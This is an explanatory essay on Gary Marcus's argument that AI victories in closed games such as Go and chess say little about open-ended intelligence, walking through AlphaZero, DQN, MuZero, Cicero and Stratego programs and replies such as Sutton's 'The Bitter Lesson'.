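# Gary Marcus's argument that game-playing AI misleads about real-world intelligence

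## How AlphaZero works and what DeepMind claimed for it

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a nativist, meaning he thinks much of the mind is built in rather than learned. Since 2018 he has argued that AI victories in games such as Go show little about intelligence in the wider world. Researchers at DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built the best-known of these game-playing programs, see these victories as evidence for learning methods that could work far beyond games.

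The disagreement depends on the distinction between closed domains and open-ended tasks. A closed domain has fixed, known rules, a limited set of moves and a clear score. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page or two, every position allows a countable number of legal moves, and each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In an open-ended task, the rules, relevant facts or measure of success are not all available in advance. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about an earlier DeepMind program, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) imagined asking a phone to plan a great backpacking trip through Europe. That task is open-ended because no rulebook lists the legal itineraries, a rail strike or a lost passport may suddenly matter, and travellers disagree about what makes a trip great.

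Go, chess and the Japanese chess variant shogi are also closed in that they are perfect-information games, in which every player always sees the full state of play.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for a typical game, against roughly 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can examine every continuation. A program can reduce the work by considering only the more promising moves, and by stopping its lookahead early and estimating who is ahead. AlphaGo, the program the paper describes, did both with neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights.

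The team first trained a "policy network", which assigns a probability to each legal move, on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal) and self-play, in which a system generates its own data by playing against itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. The team also trained a "value network" to predict the winner, using 30 million positions from self-play. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

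AlphaGo relied on what it had learned from human games even when choosing moves during play. Its search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with a copy that had become stronger through self-play. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had narrowed the copy towards a single best one.

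AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random weights and received only the stones on the board and their recent history as input. It merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped "rollouts", the fast simulated games that AlphaGo had played to the end to judge a position. A first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. The resulting program won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The program it produced won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned first from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

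In the same paper, the team trained an identical network on human games alone as a control. This network was better than the self-taught one at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. The self-taught program learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons, only late in training.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of what was still specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had trained on eight versions of each position, because rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forward, and AlphaZero did not use it even in Go. The team also allowed for draws and used the same settings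 for chess, shogi and Go, except for a noise level scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They used one algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy for each.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
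| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The short training times relied on a great deal of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The training time reported for Go also changed when the work appeared in the journal *Science* a year later. The Next Web's *DeepMind's AlphaZero AI is the new champion in chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) gave it as 13 days.

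The chess result impressed specialists because Stockfish represented decades of human effort. Its programmers had built in features such as king safety and pawn structure, along with a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong.

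### One move, step by step

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which guides the search for a good one. The other is a number *v*, the expected result for the player whose turn it is, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In a game without draws, a *v* of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a way of choosing a move by exploring likely continuations and averaging how they turn out. During training AlphaZero explored 800 continuations, or "simulations", per move. For every move in its growing tree of positions the search keeps three numbers: the network's proposal *P*, the count *N* of simulations that have passed through the move, and the average value *Q* of the positions those simulations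 reached. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score, where

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + *N*)

and *c* is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The part after *Q* is a bonus. It is large for moves that the network favours and shrinks as the search visits them.

Suppose a chess position has three reasonable moves, *c* is 1, and the search has completed 16 simulations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

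| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Advance the knight | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Push a pawn | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network initially ranked castling first, but the knight move has scored better so far, and the 17th simulation follows it. The program uses the rules of chess to work out the resulting position, picks the opponent's reply by applying the same formula from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates every move along the path. The knight move's count rises to 6, and an evaluation of 0.48 in favour of the player who is choosing raises its average from 0.30 to 0.33, which is (5 × 0.30 + 0.48) ÷ 6.

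After 800 simulations the counts might be 72 for castling, 724 for the knight and 4 for the pawn. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it would move the knight. In training it picks at random in proportion to the counts, so it would still castle 9% of the time. It also adds some noise to the network's move probabilities during training so that the search occasionally tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Counts are a safer guide than averages because a single overly high evaluation can raise the average of a move that the search has barely examined. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

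The game continues this way, with AlphaZero choosing for both sides, until the rules declare a result. Every position then becomes a training example with two targets: the search's visit proportions (9%, 90.5% and 0.5% above) and the final result *z*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where π stands for the visit proportions and *p* for the network's own proposals. A further small term discourages large weights. If the network had rated the example position at 0.20 and the player went on to win, the first part would be (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. The second part would be about 1.15, and it would fall to about 0.33 if the network's proposals came to match the search's proportions exactly.

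AlphaZero improves itself because its search usually picks better moves than the network alone. Training brings the network's choices closer to the search's, the improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. The corrections come from the search and from the rules that decide who won, with no person marking moves as good or bad.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes during play. They rated AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The full program scored 5,185. The same network without search scored 3,055, slightly below the original AlphaGo of 2015.

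### The earlier Atari system

DeepMind had already published a game-playing system with a quite different design, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Kumaran and Hassabis listed its inputs as the raw pixels on the screen, the set of available actions and the score. DeepMind did not give it the rules of any game or tell it which pixels showed the ball. Its network used the pixels to estimate how much future score each joystick action would bring, and it learned by replaying samples of its stored past play.

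DQN used the same architecture and settings for all 49 games. It did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games, and it reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level on more than half of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

AlphaZero can look ahead because its programmers supplied the rules, which let it compute the exact position that any move would produce. DQN, the Atari system, had neither the rules nor a tree search, so it could only react to the screen. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned a substitute for the rules.) In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) judged DQN closer to a true blank slate than any of the three board-game programs. He called those three "AlphaStar", a name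 DeepMind later gave to an unrelated program that plays StarCraft.

### The claim

The dispute centres on the phrase *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", which philosophers have long used for a mind whose contents all come from experience. Silver and colleagues used it in the abstract and closing paragraph of the AlphaGo Zero paper. They described an algorithm that learns "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". They concluded that reinforcement learning works on its own "even in the most challenging of domains", and that a program can reach superhuman level "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules".

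According to the paper's Methods section, the "basic rules" given to AlphaGo Zero covered the legal moves in any position, the position each move leads to, when a game ends and how to score it. The program's input also had the shape of the 19 × 19 board, and it exploited the symmetries of Go. Silver's team stated that it used no other domain knowledge, and that these items would have to be replaced to teach the program a different game. The list does not include tree search, which DeepMind's researchers treated as a general method rather than as knowledge about Go. Marcus's objection to the words "tabula rasa" starts with this treatment of tree search.

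DeepMind's statements about how widely the method would apply varied with the audience. In the Methods section, the team called the approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", but added that very similar algorithms had worked in video games, robotics and industrial control. The conclusion does not include this restriction. In *AlphaGo Zero*, written for the public on the day of publication, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", including protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

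Before AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2016) had already called their methods general purpose in *AlphaGo* and named climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases as possible uses. In December 2018 David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaZero, told reporters that beating Lee Sedol had been only the start of an effort to build a "general-purpose learning system" (VentureBeat, 2018). He meant a system that could teach itself many different games, and AlphaZero was the next step towards it.

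## Marcus's case that game victories mislead

Marcus had disputed this ambition earlier in 2018, though he accepted that the programs play superbly. He argued that AlphaGo Zero's success is weak evidence for learning from a blank slate, because people had built a good deal of structure into it before its first game. That structure also suited a narrow class of games, so the success gives little reason to expect the same methods to work on open-ended tasks. In another paper that year, he added that game-playing systems often fail when someone changes the game slightly.

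### A formula for built-in structure

Marcus describes any mind, biological or artificial, with a formula:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Marcus calls the first three variables innate, meaning they are acquired independently of learning. In a program, they consist of whatever the designers supply before training.

- *a* stands for algorithms, such as a rule for adjusting weights or a method of search.
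- *r* stands for representational formats, the forms in which a system can hold information, such as a grid or a tree.
- *k* stands for knowledge, such as the fact that pawns move only forward.
- *e* stands for experience.

Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, since Marcus doesn't specify *f* or explain how to measure the variables, but it works as a checklist. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Marcus thinks no working system can start with nothing built in. He cites David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem (1996), which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing one already favours some problems over others. The dispute is therefore about what to build in and how much.

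Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari system:

| Built in before training | Atari system | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | No | Yes |
| Game-specific layout | No (pixels, score and joystick actions only) | Yes (the Go board) |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes |
| Use of symmetries | No | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | No | Yes |

Convolution makes a network apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, so it can recognise a shape in one corner of the board after learning it in another. Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if a version without convolution, or something like it, played as well after similar training. He counted tree search towards both *a* and *r*, because it combines a procedure with a tree-shaped way of storing positions. He also pointed out that the designers knew Go well. Ten of the paper's seventeen authors had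 worked on the original AlphaGo, and another was Fan Hui, the European champion it had beaten.

### Does the structure explain the strong play?

Marcus inferred from this comparison that AlphaGo Zero's better play came partly from its extra structure. This inference depends on the Atari system being bad at Go, which he assumed without showing. The assumption is plausible, since the Atari system cannot look ahead. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the system on Go, seen it fail and left the failure unpublished, but he offered no evidence. Even if it did fail, the failure would not show which difference between the systems was responsible, because they also differed in their training methods.

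DeepMind's own measurements support him better than this comparison does. AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped steeply when the team switched off its search. The strength that remained also came partly from search, because the network had learned by imitating the search's choices. The case for the symmetries on Marcus's list is much weaker, since AlphaZero did without them and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero at Go.

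Some of the disagreement is about words. DeepMind used the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of its Go paper, and Marcus worried that a naive reader would think the program had worked out everything from experience. But DeepMind had made an exception for the rules, and journalists reported it. Quanta Magazine (2018), for example, wrote that the program "started with the game's rules". DeepMind meant that the program had no human games to copy and no advice about good play. Marcus counts anything a system has before learning as built in, including its search method. So AlphaGo Zero can lack human knowledge in DeepMind's sense and still be far from a blank slate in his. Better definitions would not settle whether a program could learn the built-in parts for itself. DeepMind's later program MuZero tested this for the rules.

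Marcus also praised the programs more than his title suggests. He called them "a marvel of AI engineering" and praised them as hybrids of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and older symbolic techniques such as tree search. He had been advocating a similar design, but he complained that DeepMind had presented a success for hybrids as a success for learning alone.

Marcus separated a negative argument from a positive one and called the positive one weaker. The negative argument is that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed, and would probably do worse if it removed the rest. He considered both parts "indisputable", but the second is a prediction. The positive argument is that adding the right structure improves AI. He thought this was sound for board games and Atari, but said nobody knew how general it was, because no one had systematically searched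 for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many tasks.

### What Marcus would build in

Marcus had a preliminary list of candidates. He presented it in October 2017 at New York University, in a debate with Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The ten items came from his own earlier book on the mind and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on what infants know:

1. representations of objects
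2. structured representations like those of algebra
3. operations over variables, meaning rules that apply to any value, as "double it" does
4. a distinction between types and tokens, such as cups in general and this cup
5. ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
6. affordances, meaning what an object allows someone to do with it
7. contiguity in space and time
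8. causality
9. translational invariance, meaning that an object remains the same when it moves
10. the weighing of costs and benefits

Marcus later regretted leaving out time. He left out tree search because he thought people probably learn to look ahead in games by combining more basic abilities, such as reasoning about time, causes and other people's intentions.

When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed him on the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten items needed to be innate. Marcus replied in his paper that LeCun's most famous contribution was convolution, which builds in the ninth. LeCun himself had written in 1989 that networks generalise better as more knowledge is built in. Marcus's reply is a good one to someone who wants nothing built in, but it doesn't show that machines need the other nine.

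For problems outside games, Marcus relied mainly on evidence about people and animals. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of examples. Such findings suggest that evolution gave human learners a head start. They don't settle whether a machine with far more experience could do without one, and Marcus agreed that this was an empirical question. But he objected to calling evolution just a slower form of learning. He thought this stretched the word "learning" to cover both sides of the debate, and he saw evolution as a way of producing creatures born with knowledge.

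### How far success in games reaches

Marcus's argument about scope applies regardless of how much machinery DeepMind built into its systems. He described a "reductive" strategy in which DeepMind gets a system to succeed at a task, then removes as much built-in machinery as possible while keeping the performance. If this leaves a small set of parts that is enough for Go, chess and shogi, the result shows that those parts are enough for similar problems, but not for all problems. Marcus expected them to become less effective as tasks grew less like the original games.

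He defined "similar" by five properties. The games have two players, are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), are deterministic (no dice), are discrete (separate moves that a program can list) and give both players perfect information. AlphaZero's search uses all five. It can compute the exact position that follows a move because nothing is hidden or random. It can describe how well both sides are doing with a single number because the game has two players and is zero-sum. It can also divide its computation among the moves because it can list them all. A traveller planning a trip through Europe has almost none of these advantages.

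Even other games make different demands. Marcus mentioned *Civilization*, which involves investing under uncertainty, *Diplomacy*, which involves forming alliances, and charades, which involves acting and guessing what other people have in mind. DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, needed a different though related set of built-in structures. He also thought AlphaGo Zero's grasp of Go was narrow. Unlike a human player, it could not answer questions about the board, such as whether the stones form a symmetrical pattern, and it would probably have needed retraining to try to lose or to play on a board of a different size.

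This argument limits what the victories prove, and it would hold even if DeepMind's methods later worked in other domains. Marcus was less fair when he complained that the AlphaGo Zero paper's conclusions included no statement about scope, since its Methods section included one close to his own position.

A central theme of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus's 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that AI's achievements had come in closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the real world is open-ended. They argue that the methods behind those achievements are too narrow for genuine intelligence. According to a summary by Shortform, they think developers mistake progress on small, clearly bounded tasks, such as playing chess or getting a robot to climb stairs, for progress towards larger goals.

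Marcus made the argument more concretely in the *Gary Marcus* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that year. He said a Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, while the next sentence in a book "could be anything". He concluded that the technology behind AlphaGo would make no progress on reading. Fridman objected that language is also quite constrained, and closer to Go than the physical world is. Marcus's broader claim in the episode, that reading was "completely outside the current technology", has held up poorly, since language models now handle long and difficult texts. But those models first learned from enormous amounts of human writing, rather than through AlphaGo's combination of self-play and tree search.

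### Small changes to familiar games

If a system has learned what a ball or a wall is, moving the wall shouldn't defeat it. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) applied this test to the claim, made in a widely shared video, that after 240 minutes of training on Breakout the Atari system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best technique. He thought this credited the system with concepts of "tunnel" and "wall" that it didn't have. In his view, it had learned which actions worked in a narrow set of situations.

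His main evidence came from Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, a paper by researchers at the company Vicarious. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans with them. These are the average scores:

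| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, with object information | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in mid-screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Marcus presented this as a trained agent failing when the game changed, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so nobody can tell how far its score fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, whereas researchers commonly train Atari agents on 200 million, so it may not have been playing well to begin with. Marcus noted that the rival system apparently lacked the Atari program's ability to learn many different games.

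Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in a much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested agents trained for 200 million frames and scored them before and after each change. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. That should not matter to a player who watches the ball, but earlier work had shown that agents learn to track the opponent's paddle instead, because it normally moves up and down with the ball.

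The team also recruited about 130 people. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the games, got slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents did worse.

The comparison somewhat favours people, who could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game while the agents could not. People also already knew what cars and roads are. But that is close to Marcus's own point. Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels, which resembles the first of his ten items. Colour changes barely affected these agents. One such design, which uses decision trees to choose its actions, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.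 Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in these agents, so built-in objects helped but did not solve the problem.

Two further studies appeared in 2026. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit them freely, and tested one standard learning method on 15 of them. Performance fell under most changes, including those that simplified the game. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so this was not a fully independent check. The JAXtari team also warned that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show a shallow grasp of the original game.

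In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. After six hours of learning on one robot, agents played the same games on a second robot of identical design and did worse in all six games tested. In Pong, they moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, the team let agents continue learning on the second robot, and their play improved. This suggests continued learning as an alternative to more built-in structure, although people rarely need hours to adjust to a different joystick.

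An agent can also play well with a poor internal picture of the game. Some newer Atari agents learn a world model, an internal representation of a situation that they update as the situation changes, and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five of these agents. In their simulated games of Pong, balls and paddles vanished, and balls reversed direction for no reason. The researchers then froze the finished models and trained new players entirely inside them. The new players scored lower than normally trained ones in 23 of 26 Atari games when they learned inside models from the agent DreamerV3, and in all 26 with models from another agent, STORM. The study trained each agent only once, so the exact counts could shift. Still, the vanishing balls fit Marcus's warning that hitting a ball reliably does not show that a system has the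 concept of a ball.

All of this evidence comes from Atari agents, which have no built-in rules or tree search, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero is equally fragile. The closest test for board games is the later defeat of KataGo, a strong Go program.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, one of the games Marcus had said AlphaZero's methods might not handle. Players negotiate in private, may lie to each other, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of a group of professionals and amateurs in an online "blitz" version with five minutes per move, and only one human player suspected it was a bot.

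Marcus and Davis responded within days in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM. They called the result "genuinely impressive" and argued that it supported their view of built-in structure. Cicero was a collection of hand-designed modules, including a strategy component based on game theory, a language model and a filter that removed nonsensical messages. Its training data included 125,300 human games, 40,400 of them with dialogue. Experts also labelled thousands of messages for quality, and the team built datasets to correct particular weaknesses, such as miscounting the pieces on the board.

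In 2018, Marcus wrote that Diplomacy demands "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want. He and Davis later observed that Cicero succeeded without directly representing thoughts such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland". That observation fits less well with his earlier claim, since it means a machine can do well at the game in another way, at least in its fast version.

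Marcus and Davis mainly doubted Cicero's capacity for transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on another. Human players could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with a new rule that let forces travel by air. Cicero had no simple way to take in such changes, and they guessed that it would need retraining almost from scratch. They also doubted that much of its specific design would carry over to bidding in bridge, negotiating a work schedule or planning a wedding. They had not tested any of this, and said that the system was too complex for confident predictions.

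They acknowledged that AlphaZero would be easier to adapt to a new version of its game. Engineers would need to do very little new work to prepare it for a 20 × 20 Go board, because it could generate its own games. For a new version of Diplomacy, Cicero's designers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 or so games. Human data and hand-built parts had helped Cicero play a more open-ended game than Go, but they also made it harder to adapt than the self-taught program Marcus had criticised.

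## The reply from DeepMind and its allies

Researchers who disagree with Marcus accept that people built structure into the early game-playing programs, but they expect learning to replace most of it. They also point out that the methods behind AlphaGo have already worked outside games. Few of them were answering Marcus directly, though LeCun did in their 2017 debate. The two texts most relevant to his argument, DeepMind's paper on MuZero and Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", don't mention him.

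### Learning the rules

AlphaZero could plan only because its programmers had given it the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, saw this as the obstacle to using such programs in robotics or industrial control, where nobody can supply a perfect simulator. Their program, MuZero, keeps the tree search but learns its own model of the game and searches inside that. The model consists of three functions, which neural networks compute:

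- The representation function turns recent board positions or video frames into a "hidden state", which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does.

To evaluate a knight move in chess, AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the resulting board. MuZero instead feeds the move and its current hidden state, a block of numbers, into its dynamics function, which produces a new hidden state. Its prediction function evaluates that state and proposes replies, which later simulations feed into the dynamics function. The search can continue past checkmate because nothing inside it marks the end of the game. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result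 from there.

To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a game it has played, feeds in the next five moves that it actually made, and compares its predictions with what happened. It adjusts its weights to reduce

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

where the sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. The reward target is the points scored at that step. For board games, the value and policy targets and the small extra term for large weights are the same as AlphaZero's. Nothing in the formula requires the hidden state to resemble a board. MuZero is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

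MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It also played 57 Atari games, where its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the previous best system on 42 of them. After 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, a version designed to learn from less data reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best earlier system with the same amount of play. Marcus had complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game at all, while people pick them up quickly. MuZero can learn the rules, but more slowly than people do.

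In terms of Marcus's formula, MuZero changes less than its results might suggest:

| Variable | What MuZero no longer needs | What its designers still supply |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (algorithms) | Nothing | Tree search and the training method |
| *r* (representations) | Exact board positions inside the search | The search tree, convolution and a board-shaped input |
| *k* (knowledge) | The rules inside the search | The legal moves in the current position |

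Some knowledge of the games also remains in the settings. For chess, the team showed the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing how chess games are drawn.

MuZero tests a prediction Marcus made in 2018, that a system covering both Atari and board games would probably need a broader set of built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero does have more than the old Atari system, which had no search and no model. Compared with AlphaZero, it adds the dynamics function and some adjustments for games with running scores, but it drops the rules from the search. Marcus could still argue that the number of parts went up. But MuZero uses less game knowledge than AlphaZero and plays no worse, whereas Marcus expected that removing more human knowledge would make play worse.

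Marcus's argument holds up better on tree search. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with one that uses no search, keeping network size and the amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The test is fairer than Marcus's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with the Atari system, though it covers only one game. Search during play mattered less in Atari. MuZero did well there even without looking ahead, and extra simulations stopped helping at around 100 per move, whereas in Go longer searches kept improving its play.

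### Guessing at hidden pieces

MuZero's designers did not try games with hidden information, such as poker. In Stratego, an extreme case, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights one of their own. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

AlphaZero's kind of search doesn't carry over easily, because the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. Suppose a player advances a piece towards the enemy. If the player does this only with strong pieces, the opponent will retreat, so bluffing with a weak piece will work. But if the player bluffs too often, the opponent will attack and the bluff will fail. A program therefore has to work out how often to make each move, as well as which moves are good.

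DeepMind used a different method for Stratego. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that combined game theory with learning that used no model of the game. The program was strong, but the best human players remained better.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a match between Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, and Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, even though Niemeijer could study its habits over three weeks and it could not adapt to his. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepMind's program.

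Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. A third, the belief network, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from self-play games, where those identities are available. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible versions of the full board. It then plays out each candidate move on them, averages the results and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well. It picks a move at random according to those probabilities, which makes its bluffs hard to detect.

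This fits Marcus's view that different kinds of game need different machinery. AlphaZero neither has nor needs a belief network. Sokota's team also separated setup from movement by hand, because they considered the two tasks unrelated. They supplied a simulator of the rules, though MuZero had shown that a program could learn to play without one. They nevertheless call their method *tabula rasa*, in DeepMind's sense of learning without human games.

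But the same general design also works beyond Stratego. It produced the first superhuman player of a faster variant, Barrage Stratego. It also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. So Ataraxos's additions to AlphaZero's design seem useful for handling hidden information in general.

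Some games with hidden information may need even less. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game through a plain form of self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

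MIT's announcement *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggests that Ataraxos could someday help people make strategic decisions when information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues are more careful, saying the approach is within reach for problems that have "fast, accurate simulators", a restriction Marcus would probably accept.

### The long run

Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has a broader reason to resist Marcus's programme. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he looked back over 70 years of AI and found the same pattern several times. Researchers build in their own understanding of a problem, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes their approach.

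Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

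Marcus's ten-item list is close to what Sutton warns against. Sutton says designers should not build in simple ways of thinking about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the world is too complicated for them. He wants systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

The essay's main weakness as a reply to Marcus is that Sutton's general methods also contain human ideas. Sutton approves of tree search and notes that modern vision systems use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, all of which Marcus counts as built-in structure. The two men therefore agree about much of what made AlphaZero work, but disagree about whether objects and causes belong in the same category as search. Sutton's examples can't settle this because they are all tasks with a clear measure of success, where more computing power could improve results.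 It is not obvious that planning a trip or running a business is like that.

The essay was still influential. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, observing that the essay matched the outlook of many newcomers to AI, who would rather add computing power to a learning network than design specialised structure.

Marcus had already questioned whether less built-in structure is better, even if a system could learn everything. A newborn ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error. He thought a robot might likewise be better off if it could already walk when it left the factory.

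Silver, Sutton and two colleagues later conceded something very similar in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn. But they think such knowledge will be limited, because designers find it hard to construct and an animal or machine has only so much room for it. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced polar bears or lions, and inborn knowledge could not cover every possible life.

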